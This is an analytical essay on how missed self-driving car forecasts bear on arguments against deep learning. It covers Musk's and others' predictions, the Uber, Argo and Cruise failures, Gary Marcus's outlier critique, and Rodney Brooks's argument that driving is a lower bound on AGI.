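# Self-driving car delays as an argument against deep learning

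## What was promised for self-driving cars, and what arrived

Self-driving car delays are a standard example in arguments about deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on large sets of examples instead of programming rules by hand. From about 2012, car makers and technology companies announced dates by which cars would drive themselves, many of them around 2020, but missed those dates. Critics of deep learning take this as proof that the method is flawed because a system that learns from examples handles situations that resemble them but fails in rare ones. They apply the same argument to chatbots such as ChatGPT and to the software agents that companies now build on them. Others see the delays as an ordinary engineering slip, the kind that happens when a company promises a product based on a demonstration.

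### How the cars learn, and some terms

A neural network consists of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a squashed version of the total to the next layer. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) dates the unit's design to 1960 or earlier. "Deep" refers only to the number of layers. Deep networks had about twelve by 2012, when they overtook rival approaches to computer vision.

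Suppose engineers want to train a network to detect cyclists. They give it a camera image in which a person has marked the cyclist, and at first its answer is little better than a guess. A procedure called backpropagation then works back through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After many such corrections, the network can detect cyclists in images that were not in its training data. But nobody has written down what a cyclist looks like, and the weights contain no rule that an engineer could look up. How the car responds to a cyclist towing a canoe depends on how closely the image resembles the training examples.

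The cyclist with the canoe is an edge case (some engineers say "corner case"), an unusual situation that a system rarely or never encountered in training. One edge case matters little. The difficulty is the long tail, the very large number of different edge cases that are each rare but together common enough to matter. A car may never encounter a canoe on a bicycle but still encounter something equally odd every month.

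Most of the promises concerned Level 4 or Level 5 on a scale of automation from 0 to 5 maintained by the engineering body SAE International. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, defines a Level 4 system as one that does all the driving within limited service areas and needs no human driver there. A Level 5 system does the same on all roads and in all conditions. At the start of 2026, Brooks knew of no company that claimed Level 5.

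A robotaxi is a taxi that carries paying passengers with no human driver or safety monitor in the car. Before companies reach that stage, they test with a safety driver, an employee who sits at the wheel, watches the road and takes over when the software makes a mistake. After removing the safety driver, robotaxi companies still use remote assistance, in which a person in an operations centre sends advice or commands to a driverless car that requests help. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that SAE distinguishes this from remote driving. A remote assistant can tell a stuck car where to go while the car still does the driving, but a remote driver takes over the whole task, which SAE does not count as automated driving.

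Brooks is less forgiving. He argues that Level 4 was supposed to mean no human would need to step in, so a taxi with people on call is "somewhat less than that in reality". This disagreement affects how many of the old promises count as broken.

### The forecasts and their outcomes

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the best-known forecasts, and his original statements included some caveats. *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) reported the first, from an interview in which he predicted "complete autonomy in approximately two years". Musk allowed another year for regulators to approve it, and five or more in some places. He called this "level 4", using an older scale. The US Department of Transportation defined Level 4 on that scale as the top grade, a car that could handle an entire trip. Musk also set a demanding standard, that the car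 be less likely to have an accident than a human driver. Fifteen months earlier, he had thought the technology was five or six years away.

In the same interview, Musk showed that he knew about the long tail, though he expected the problem to be solved in two years. He dismissed a rival, the hacker George Hotz, who had built a self-driving car in his garage, by saying that Hotz's 2,000 lines of code could not cover the "8 billion corner cases" of the real world. "Demoware is easy; production software is hard," he said.

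In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars would have the cameras and computers to drive themselves. *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech* (Fehrenbacher, 2016) reported that Musk described this hardware as Level 5. Musk also set a goal of a demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which Inverse quoted him as saying would happen "without the need for a single touch". At the TED conference in April 2017, he said the drive was still on track for November or December, and he thought owners would be able to sleep safely through a journey in about two years, according to the transcript in Electrek's *Elon Musk on Boring Company, Semi-Truck, Mars*. He added that a car that worked 99.9% of the time would not be good enough for that, because nobody should sleep in a car that crashes on one trip in a thousand.

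Musk made the boldest forecast at an event for investors in April 2019. Dennin, in *Tesla Autonomy Day*, quotes him as promising that Tesla would "for sure" have more than a million robotaxis in service the following year, though not everywhere, because some regulators would be slower than others. A few weeks later, Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, proposed checking this by counting the Teslas that carried paying members of the public on ordinary streets, to destinations the passengers chose, with no safety driver. He predicted that there would be none on the last day of 2020.

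Many others made forecasts like Musk's. Brooks, who once directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, keeps a slide of industry forecasts for his talks. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) describes the slide as a snapshot from 27 March 2017. Its source is probably Driverless Future's web page *Autonomous car forecasts*, which lists much the same forecasts and where they came from. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that the company would have driverless cars on the market by 2018. Andrew Ng, a leading deep learning researcher and then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, expected large numbers on the road by 2019. The start-up NuTonomy aimed to have taxi fleets in ten cities by 2020, and Ford aimed to have cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2021.

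| Date of forecast | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Musk: "complete autonomy" for Tesla cars | End of 2017 | Missed. In late 2026 Tesla still sells its customers a system that they must supervise |
| October 2016, repeated April 2017 | Musk: Los Angeles to New York without a touch | End of 2017 | Missed, and still not done in May 2019 |
| April 2017 | Musk: owners can sleep during the journey | About 2019 | Missed |
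| April 2019 | Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None at the end of 2020, as Brooks had forecast |
| Up to March 2017 | Twenty forecasts on Brooks's slide | Eighteen by the end of 2025 | None met, by Brooks's count in January 2026 |

Slow regulators explain little of this. Tesla missed the date for its cross-country run even though it did not need to wait for approval of driverless cars. The run was to be a demonstration, with a person in the car who could have taken the wheel.

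Brooks's count of zero is stricter than it looks. In October 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a taxi service to the public in a suburb of Phoenix, with nobody at the wheel. Brooks refused to call it driverless because Waymo had remote overseers, but SAE's definitions allow remote assistance at Level 4. A more lenient judge might also accept the vaguer forecasts on Driverless Future's list, such as a General Motors manager's remark in 2016 that most of the industry expected self-driving cars on the road by 2020 or sooner. NuTonomy's forecast of ten cities and Ford's of cars without pedals would still count as failures. Brooks also gave different totals for the forecasts on his slide, twenty-one in 2021 and twenty in 2026.

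The sceptics also got some things wrong. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had something in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early by his own reckoning, though he still objected to the people behind it.

The table shows that the forecasts were bad but not why, and Brooks has offered several explanations. In 2021 he blamed the long tail of rare situations, but added that the industry had not even reached the far end of it, and that "some pretty common aspects of normal driving" had been enough to hold the cars up. Brooks (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I*, faulted the assumption that driverless cars would replace human drivers one for one on unchanged roads. He thought driverless cars could have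 come much sooner with equipment built into the roads. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an essay of August 2026, Brooks attributes bad technology forecasts in general to confusing the pace of research with the pace of deployment. Only the first explanation has much to do with learning from examples, and even that one is partly about common situations. Brin's forecast dates from September 2012, before deep learning had taken over computer vision, so its failure can hardly count against faith in deep learning.

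### The shake-out

Three companies that had spent heavily on driverless cars gave up between 2020 and 2024.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving test car. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and each time it lost the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path.

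Herzberg was crossing the road away from a crossing, as pedestrians do every day, though people often cite her death as an edge case and the bicycle at her side may well have confused the classifier. The investigators also found that Uber's engineers had not designed the system to allow for such pedestrians, a failure of specification that would have been a failure in a hand-written program too. Uber stopped its road tests for most of that year. In December 2020 it handed the whole division to Aurora along with $400 million in cash, which Brooks called a price of minus $400 million. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, had by then spoken of driverless cars taking "30 to 50 years" to spread.

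Argo AI, a Pittsburgh company that Ford and Volkswagen had backed with billions of dollars, closed in October 2022 without having killed anyone or suffered a public disaster. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Its management had concluded that profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off and that driver-assistance systems would make money sooner. Of the closures, Argo's best fits the explanation that the engineering was simply behind schedule, since the work was taking longer than the owners were willing to fund.

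Cruise, which General Motors owned, got much further. It was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the center of a major city, San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. Its normal response to a side impact was to pull over, so the car dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

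This crash can fairly be called an edge case. Few test programmes would have included a pedestrian who is thrown from the side off another vehicle's bonnet and ends up where no sensor can see her well. A human driver could also have hit her, but would probably have got out to look before moving the car.

The accident was only one reason Cruise failed. The company was "not entirely forthcoming", as Brooks puts it, and California's regulators said that it had at first withheld the dragging from them. They suspended its permits that same month. Hiltzik, in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, adds that the authorities already had complaints about robotaxis blocking traffic and obstructing emergency crews. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023. General Motors kept the company going for another year, then ended the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time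 and money needed to expand in an increasingly crowded market.

Robotaxi services continued after all three companies were gone. As of December 2026, Waymo carries paying passengers every day with nobody at the wheel, and Tesla and Amazon's Zoox run smaller driverless services. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks found Waymo in five major US cities in 2025 and expected it to reach ten in 2026.

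## The argument that rare situations defeat systems that learn from examples

Robotaxis now carry passengers every day, so nobody can argue from the delays that driverless cars are impossible. The best-known argument does not need that claim. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for a decade that driverless cars reveal a weakness in all systems that learn from examples, chatbots included. He has made the case piecemeal, in interviews and short essays. At its strongest it has five premises:

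1. A learned system performs well in situations that resemble its training data.
2. The world keeps producing situations that do not resemble that data, however much of it there is.
3. People cope with such situations because they can reason from general, abstract knowledge.
4. More data does not give a learned system that kind of reasoning.
5. Language models (the networks behind chatbots, which learn to predict text) learn in the same way as the networks in cars, so they share the weakness.

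If all five are true, driverless cars will go on failing in rare situations until engineers add something besides data, and language models will fail in the same way wherever a rare mistake matters. It would also mean that companies missed their deadlines because they were trying to fix these failures by gathering data, which cannot fix them.

### Snow, parades and wet concrete

In *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, an interview for the website Edge, Marcus (2016) called driverless cars "terrific" in clear weather in Palo Alto but expected them to have trouble with snow, rain and anything else they had not encountered before. According to one journalist, Google's great success of late 2015 had been getting its cars to recognise leaves. Marcus worried about how many other things were like leaves, each too uncommon to supply much data. Unfamiliar driving behaviour could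 be as hard for the cars as unfamiliar weather, and a car that had learned among the relaxed drivers of Palo Alto might not cope with New York.

Marcus's best example was a parade. A driver who has seen few parades can still reason that there are a lot of people in the road and that it would be wise to stop and wait. He said a self-driving car might get this right, or it might be confused because the crowd did not match what it had learned about individual pedestrians.

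These examples illustrate a problem with how engineers test learned systems. They train a network on one set of examples and test it on another, which usually comes from the same source. A good score shows that the network can handle similar examples, but not that it will work in a different place. Marcus said it was hard to know what a car trained in Palo Alto would do in Iraq. An occasional mistake hardly matters for many products, such as a website that recommends four books and gets one wrong, but a car has to be right almost every time.

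In 2016, Marcus said these problems "can be solved eventually", but he left open whether that would take ten years or fifty.

Marcus was harsher seven years later, in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*. In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to operate at all hours across San Francisco, and a technology enthusiast wrote on X that the promised self-driving cars had arrived, only "slightly late". Marcus replied that edge cases were still unsolved after more than $100 billion of spending. Within days of the decision a driverless car had got stuck in wet concrete, and he wrote, "No matter how much data these things are trained on, there's always something new." Ten more cars had stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their operations centre. He expected the same pattern in automated doctors, virtual assistants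 and home robots, "probably for years to come".

The car in the concrete fits Marcus's argument well, but the stalled cars do not. A lost connection is an ordinary fault that engineers can foresee, and the remedy is a better fallback, however the car learned to drive. Marcus also conceded that snow and rain were less of a problem than they had been in 2016. Both were his own examples of unfamiliar conditions, so this improvement counts against a theory in which more data does not help.

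In late 2023, after news reports on how often Cruise's cars requested human help, Marcus wrote in *Rethinking "driverless cars"* that people would probably come to see the whole industry as "an epic fail, crushed by outliers". "Outlier" is his usual word for an edge case.

### The overturned trailer

In 2024 Marcus expanded the point about outliers from a criticism of self-driving cars into a general theory of what is wrong with AI. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he wrote that current machine learning is "lousy at outliers" and predicted that the industry built on it would collapse because so many people had not understood this.

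He took his main example from a Wall Street Journal video about a Tesla that crashed at an overturned double trailer while on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. In the video, Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that the system had no training pictures of an overturned double trailer and so "just didn't know what it was". The trailer had lights, but in unusual positions. Koopman says a person would clearly have seen that something big was in the middle of the road.

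Koopman's last remark matters most to Marcus. A driver does not need to identify the trailer to brake. Marcus wants cars to have a general rule, "don't run into big things", that applies to a trailer whether it is on its side or its wheels. He thinks neural networks have no good way to learn rules that general. They can learn to avoid trailers, cars and walls from pictures of each, but how well they avoid a new object depends on how closely it resembles those.

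### Verbs, even numbers and a proposed remedy

Marcus held this view long before he applied it to driverless cars. In the early 1990s he and the psychologist Steven Pinker studied how children learn the English past tense. Children have to learn each irregular verb, such as "sing" or "go", from examples, helped by resemblances among them. Most verbs add "-ed". Researchers who favoured neural networks tried to handle both kinds with a single network that worked by similarity. Marcus and Pinker argued that the mind uses two mechanisms, a network-like memory for the irregular verbs and a rule for the rest.

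Their evidence was that people can apply the rule to form or understand the past tense of verbs unlike any they have heard. Pinker's example was a sentence in which Yeltsin "outgorbacheved" Gorbachev.

In 1998 Marcus tested the same idea with numbers, as he recounts in *'Not on the Best Path'*, Hoffmann's interview with him for *Communications of the ACM*. He trained small networks on the identity function, *f*(*x*) = *x*, whose output always equals its input, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks then gave correct answers for some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones.

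The failure occurs because training changes a weight in proportion to the signal that passes through it. In binary, every even number ends in 0 (six is 110) and every odd number ends in 1 (seven is 111). The inputs in Marcus's training all ended in 0, so the weights attached to the last input digit never changed, and the network learned to always output 0 as the last digit. What it had learned about copying the other digits did not carry over to the last one. Given 111, such a network tends to answer 110. Marcus calls this property "localism" and thinks it makes trouble with outliers inherent in the method.

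The training examples fit the rule "copy every digit except the last, and end with 0" just as well as they fit plain copying. People choose plain copying because it is simpler, so Marcus showed that his networks lacked a human preference for simple rules. His experiment doesn't show whether large modern networks lack it too. Marcus says they do, and told Hoffmann that six researchers at Apple had found much the same weakness in October 2024. But current language models have no trouble forming the past tense of invented verbs, a task that he and Pinker thought needed a built-in rule.

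Marcus proposes combining the two mechanisms, as he thinks the brain does. In this approach, called neurosymbolic AI, a neural network would recognise patterns, and a symbolic system, a program that applies explicit rules to defined categories, would do the reasoning. He compares the combination to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's division of thought into a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one. He cites AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that led to a Nobel Prize, as a success of the approach. In Marketplace (2025) he was still arguing that people should program some of the rules of the world into AI systems. But he told Hoffmann that a hybrid would get "part of the way" at best.

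Working robotaxis do not necessarily refute Marcus if he is right about the remedy. Waymo combines its networks with fixed constraints, and Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that safe deployment at scale takes more than better AI.

### Cummings's lessons from driving

Missy Cummings reached a similar conclusion as a regulator. She became senior safety adviser at NHTSA in late 2021, after 20 years of designing and testing unmanned systems. In her July 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she offered five lessons for AI in general. She started from the claim that self-driving cars and chatbots work on the same principles, because a car guesses the next steering input, a chatbot guesses the next word, and neither understands the situation. She wrote that a language model may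 produce nonsense, but "a self-driving car can kill you".

Two of the lessons would apply to almost any complicated software. Automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, and a car that stops whenever it is unsure can block a street or a fire engine. The other three are specific to systems that learn from examples. Cummings argued that the failures of these systems are hard to predict, that a statistical guess is no substitute for judgement when information is missing, and that engineers must keep retraining a model as the world changes.

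She illustrated the point about judgement with a Cruise car that turned left across traffic in June 2022. It had chosen a feasible path, but halfway through, it predicted that an oncoming car would turn, which was impossible at that car's speed. The Cruise car stopped in the middle of the junction, where the other car hit it.

Cummings illustrated the point about retraining with a crash from March 2023, when a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. The company blamed a model that had estimated the position of the bus's rear end from the dimensions of a normal bus. The car's lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, had detected the bus correctly, but the model rejected that reading. Cummings warned that a fleet could have this kind of problem whenever it moved to a city with different buses.

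The bus crash is better evidence for Marcus's rule about big things than the trailer is. The car's sensors had detected a large object ahead, and a simple instruction not to hit it might have overridden the car's mistaken guess. The same could be said of the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg, whose sensors had also detected her in time.

A system that follows rules still has to recognize when each rule applies. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian was following a sensible rule, to pull over after a side impact, in a case where the rule did not apply. One reader of Marcus's 2024 essay raised this difficulty in a comment, asking how he would connect the symbols to things in the world. An over-cautious rule also creates risks. Cummings describes "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason and risks a collision from behind. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints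 about it from owners of two Tesla models. Cummings called the cause a mystery, but a car programmed to stop for anything that might be a big object would surely brake for shadows more often.

Her comparison with chatbots is less precise than her account of the crashes. She describes a language model as consulting an archive from its training, but a trained network keeps only its weights. She also wrote that language models cannot learn about something new until it has become common enough to enter their training data. This limits a model less if it can search the web and read about the new thing before answering.

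Cummings opposed banning or even pausing AI in vehicles, and she did not conclude that deep learning had reached a dead end. She asked for regulators who understood the technology and would limit where companies could use it.

### Observations and predictions among the premises

Hardly anyone disputes that learned systems do well on familiar material, but it is hard to decide what counts as familiar. There is no agreed measure of how far one street scene is from millions of others, so it is tempting to classify a scene afterwards, as similar to the training data if the car handled it and as an outlier if the car crashed. Invented verbs raise the same problem. Marcus could reply that a modern language model was trained on so much text that no new verb is unfamiliar to it. That may be true, but it would also mean that enough data can turn an outlier into a routine case. A fair test requires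 naming the unfamiliar situations in advance, as Marcus did in 2016 with snow and New York traffic.

The claim that the world never runs out of surprises is partly an observation and partly a prediction, and so far it has held up. In August 2026, three years after the wet concrete incident, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars, then in 15 US cities, kept encountering situations they had not been prepared for. But Marcus's argument also requires surprises to be frequent and dangerous enough to make the cars unfit for use. A car that stops safely when it meets something odd has not failed in that sense. A fall in serious failures per mile as fleets moved into new cities would be evidence against his argument. How quickly that rate could fall depends on how fast data can cover rare events.

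People do reason their way through strange scenes, at least when they have time, as they do with a parade. But many emergencies allow a second or less, and drivers then rely on reflex and habit, which also come from experience. People also crash in familiar situations because of drink, fatigue or a phone, so a car that reasons worse than a person could still be safer over a year of driving. To test the premise properly, researchers would have to put people and cars in the same rare situations. If people did about as badly as the cars, the premise would be wrong, or at least irrelevant to safety.

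The argument depends most on the claim that more data cannot supply reasoning, a prediction of Marcus's theory of networks. In a book of interviews published by Packt, he doubted that more data alone would make a car accurate enough for Manhattan. He said even 99.99% accuracy would be much worse than people. If that rate is per mile, it means one failure every 10,000 miles, about what an American drives in a year. In a September 2025 New York Times essay, *How to Rethink A.I.*, he made the same point about language models, which he said improve with more data "only to a degree".

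Engineers no longer have to wait for rare events, however. Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving* (2026) describes how Waymo generates realistic simulations of situations its cars seldom or never meet, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, and uses them for training. Marcus could reply that the simulator is itself a learned system and may be poor at inventing anything far from its own training data. Real events, such as a car ending up in wet concrete, can also happen without anyone having thought to simulate them. The clearest evidence against him would be a network without any hand-written rules that drove safely in a city from which it had no training data.

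The argument extends from cars to language models by analogy. Both kinds of network learn by adjusting weights to reduce error, and Marcus has collected chatbot mistakes that look like failures on outliers. Hoffmann describes the chatbots' answers to river-crossing puzzles, for example, as resembling the right solution but with absurd twists. Marcus blames such mistakes on the models' lack of any real representation of a man, a woman or a boat. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he added that models hallucinate, or state false things as fact, even after a user tells them not to. A person can apply a general instruction like that to cases nobody listed.

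But a language model's training data is far broader than a car's. It includes written accounts of parades, overturned lorries and wet concrete, and explanations of how to deal with them, so an outlier for the car may be ordinary for the chatbot. Many of Marcus's examples also come from models that companies have since replaced with much stronger ones. His theory makes the testable prediction that the newer models will still make mistakes on altered versions of familiar problems.

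### Marcus on Waymo since 2025

Marcus has softened his view of robotaxis without changing the theory behind it. In August 2023 he wrote that no truly self-driving cars existed, because all of them had a person on board or watching remotely. In January 2025, in *Review of past predictions*, he forecast with high confidence that "truly driverless cars" would remain in a modest number of cities that year, mainly in the West and mainly in good weather. This was a safe forecast, and Brooks's count of five major US cities for Waymo in 2025 is consistent with it.

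A prediction-market page, *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, attributes to him a more generous forecast that driverless taxi rides will be "common" by 2029, though available in fewer than half of the world's cities with more than 100,000 people. If the attribution is right, he no longer expects an epic fail.

He remained unimpressed in the spring of 2026, when *9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)* (Marcus, 2026) called fully autonomous vehicles "a limited experiment" in a few "fair-weather cities". He contrasted this with Sergey Brin's 2012 promise that driverless cars would be ubiquitous by 2017, a stronger promise than the one on Driverless Future's list. Fifteen cities are still few by world standards, but by August 2026 Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, a large number for a limited experiment. About ten years earlier, Marcus had said that the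 problems might take ten or fifty years to solve.

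## The argument that driving sets a lower bound on general intelligence

In May 2019 Brooks drew an argument from the delays that, unlike Marcus's, doesn't depend on a theory of how neural networks learn. People can learn to drive, so artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, must be able to drive too. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project before he ran Aurora, estimated that driverless cars were 30 to 50 years away. Brooks argued that AGI must therefore be at least that far off, arriving in 2049 or later.

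Brooks called driving "a lower bound on human level intelligence", meaning that the first AGI cannot arrive before a machine can drive as a person can. The argument is the same whether engineers use neural networks, hand-written rules or both. Some readers thought he meant that cars need AGI to drive, which he denied. Others told him that better-equipped roads would bring driverless cars sooner. He agreed, but said this had no bearing on his argument.

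Brooks was arguing against people who expected AGI soon. At a 2018 conference on human-level AI, 37% of survey respondents expected it in five to ten years, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted 2029. Brooks also called the experts in a book by Martin Ford "wildly optimistic", although their average answer was 2099. The lower bound alone doesn't justify that criticism, because 2099 is 30 years after the end of Urmson's range. Brooks also had to believe that driving is "a very low bound" and that AGI would come long after it.

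### What Urmson forecast

The argument's number comes from a single remark by Urmson, which Brooks had read in an article, that driverless cars would be slowly integrated onto the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years". A commenter objected that Urmson meant gradual adoption, and quoted four interviews in which Urmson expected the first deployments within a few years. Brooks replied that the commenter was "mining words to find a story that is not in them". He insisted that Urmson thought Level 5 was 30 to 50 years away, and that the early services in limited areas would be steps towards it.

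Urmson's 2019 statements support the commenter's view. In The Verge's interview, *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars*, he predicted small-scale deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in over another 30 to 50 years. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* quotes a similar interview with Slate, in which he expected a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years, and 30 to 50 years "until they're everywhere".

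Brooks's reading has some support from earlier statements. In March 2016 Urmson told an audience that the wait might be three years or thirty. The Next Web's *Great Techspectations* (2016) interpreted this to mean that the wait would depend on where a person lived. According to a report in Viewpoint Vancouver (2016), he thought a car able to go anywhere might be 30 years away, with less capable models arriving sooner. The near-term half of his forecast was fairly accurate. Brooks cites an estimate that Waymo had about 1,800 cars in five cities in August 2025.

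The two readings have different consequences for AGI. The inequality concerns the year a machine first gains an ability, but a phase-in also requires factories, money and permits. Treating a 50-year phase-in as the date when machines become able to drive confuses research with deployment, the mistake that Brooks himself blames for bad forecasts. Brooks's Level 5 reading avoids this mistake, but the argument then depends on one engineer's guess about a car that nobody had built.

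### Two dates that depend on each other

Even a good forecast for driving would not settle the date of AGI, because an early AGI would make driverless cars arrive early too. An AGI built in 2035 could learn to drive, so driving would arrive by 2035 as well. Anyone who gives AGI an even chance by then must give driving at least an even chance. In these interviews Urmson was forecasting the progress of driverless car companies, and he did not discuss the possibility that somebody else would build an AGI first and use it to drive. To use his 30 years as a minimum for AGI, Brooks has to assume that this won't happen, which is close to what he set out to prove.

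Brooks could answer that driving is much easier than general intelligence, so car companies will surely achieve it first. But tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, uses driving to illustrate it. In lecture slides from April, LeCun (2026) listed AI systems that pass the bar exam and prove theorems, then asked, "where are my Level-5 self-driving car and my domestic robot?" If machines gain abilities in that order, driving could be among the last. It would still set a lower bound on general intelligence, but a high one, and AGI might follow soon after it.

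One reader asked Brooks whether an AGI could drive at all, since driving seemed more reflex than reasoning. Brooks replied that a system unable to do what people can be taught to do is "not as general as a human, so it is not AGI". That makes his first premise true by definition. It also means the argument doesn't apply to AI that falls short of the definition, however powerful. Yet Brooks went on to question whether AGI could be an existential threat "any time soon". A system that writes software or proves theorems could transform an industry, or do great damage, without being able to drive.

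The argument works better as a test of whether AGI already exists. As long as no machine can learn to drive wherever a person can, nobody has built AGI in Brooks's sense.

### Brooks's forecast and Waymo's taxis

Whether machines can already drive depends partly on what counts as driving. Brooks has had to decide this publicly because he forecast in 2018 that no driverless taxi service would offer a free choice of stops before 2032. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) reproduces the original entry, which allows for a restricted service area. In the comment beside it, Brooks says the standard he had in mind was what Uber and Lyft could already do.

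In January 2024 Brooks noted that such a service had seemed close "until the dirty laundry came out", after Cruise admitted how often people helped its cars. A year later, Brooks (2025) gave Waymo partial credit, placing it in a new category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that resemble what he had said would take longer but differ from what companies had promised. He put Waymo there because remote staff help the cars and riders have less choice of where to get in and out than with a human driver.

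Brooks restated this in July 2026. He wrote of forecasts of this kind, "I do want to claim accuracy in my predictions." He described three crews who support Waymo's cars, and contrasted the cars with his company Robust AI's warehouse robots, which work without remote operators. He kept the 2032 date in his table.

In a Hacker News thread, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a user called sashank_1509 disputed this scoring, complaining that Brooks's standard was "so broad and ambiguous" that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it. Brooks had repeated reports that people intervened every mile or two. The user had heard that they intervened less than once every 100 miles, and suspected that even 1,000 miles between interventions would not satisfy Brooks.

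Brooks answers that the industry changed the definition of a self-driving car. He says that in 2018 the term meant a car that would go where it was told with no further human input, and that it now means only a car with nobody in the driver's seat. He thinks the difference matters because driverless taxis were supposed to save the cost of a driver, and remote staff bring some of that cost back.

His published record only partly supports him. Neither the 2018 entry nor the three conditions he set in 2019 for Musk's million robotaxis mention remote staff, but he called those conditions necessary, so there could be others. He had also raised the same objection to Waymo's Phoenix service by January 2021, years before the San Francisco service put his forecast in doubt, so he did not invent it to save the 2032 date.

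Brooks applies his definition unevenly, however. He also forecast that 50 of the 100 biggest US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. In July 2026 he relaxed the definition for that forecast by agreeing to count "Waymo style services" with remote operators. He risked little by doing so, since Waymo would have to more than triple The Star's count of 15 cities by the end of 2027 to prove him wrong. This looser definition would make his 2032 forecast wrong by about eight years.

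Brooks's complaint about drop-off points is better supported by the 2018 wording, which specified "arbitrary" locations. In 2024 Waymo sometimes left him half a block from his house in the rain. In the summer of 2026, as Brooks tells it, a car dropped him somewhere else even after he spent more than 20 minutes on the phone with customer support. An ordinary taxi driver would have taken him to his door. Still, a 2018 forecast of a service like Waymo's in 2024 would have been much closer to the truth than Brooks's was.

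Marcus agrees with Brooks about the definition. In his 2023 essay on Cruise, he called remotely assisted driving "semi-autonomy" and thought the news had important implications for AGI forecasts. The strict standard is right for the lower-bound argument, because an AGI would have to drive anywhere a person could, and a car that can't do so without a call centre hasn't shown that ability. But the standard can hide progress, since a car that needs help once in 1,000 miles fails it along with one that needs help every mile, even though the first is much closer to passing.

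### The teenage driver

LeCun compares how quickly machines and teenagers learn to drive. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a teenager who has never sat behind a steering wheel can learn in about 20 hours, while the best automated systems needed millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of practice runs in simulation, and still drove less reliably than people. Gairola (2026), in *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*, quotes him making the same comparison at a summit in India, where he said that no self-driving car could teach itself to drive in 20 hours "like a 17-year-old".

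Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has tried to explain the gap. In an interview quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, he was asked how a teenage driver can correct mistakes without a teacher, and replied that teenagers "have their value function". In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, a value function estimates how much future reward to expect from the present situation. A learner with a good value function knows at once, without having to crash, that drifting towards the kerb was a mistake. The post objects that this does not explain how to build such a learner.

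A poor value function may also not be what limits self-driving cars. A commenter on Brooks's 2019 post quoted Jeff Schneider, a robotics professor at Carnegie Mellon who had been an engineering lead at Uber's self-driving division. Schneider pointed out that driving supplies a constant reward signal and requires a driver to look only a few seconds ahead. He said rare events are what make driving hard for machines. If so, a better value function would shorten training but might do little to help cars handle those events.

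The usual reply to LeCun is that teenagers already know a lot about the world when they start learning to drive. A 17-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has about 100,000 hours of experience with moving objects, other people's intentions and the consequences of hitting things. Twenty hours of driving practice add 0.02% to that. A fair comparison would give the machine similar experience first and count only the training it needed afterwards.

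This reply narrows the gap but may not close it. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles, at an average of 20 miles an hour, come to 10 million hours, a hundred times the teenager's whole waking life. But Waymo didn't need all those miles to learn to drive, since it was already carrying passengers near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel in 2020, when it had driven far less. The teenager also has more to learn after the first 20 hours, since new drivers crash much more often than experienced ones.

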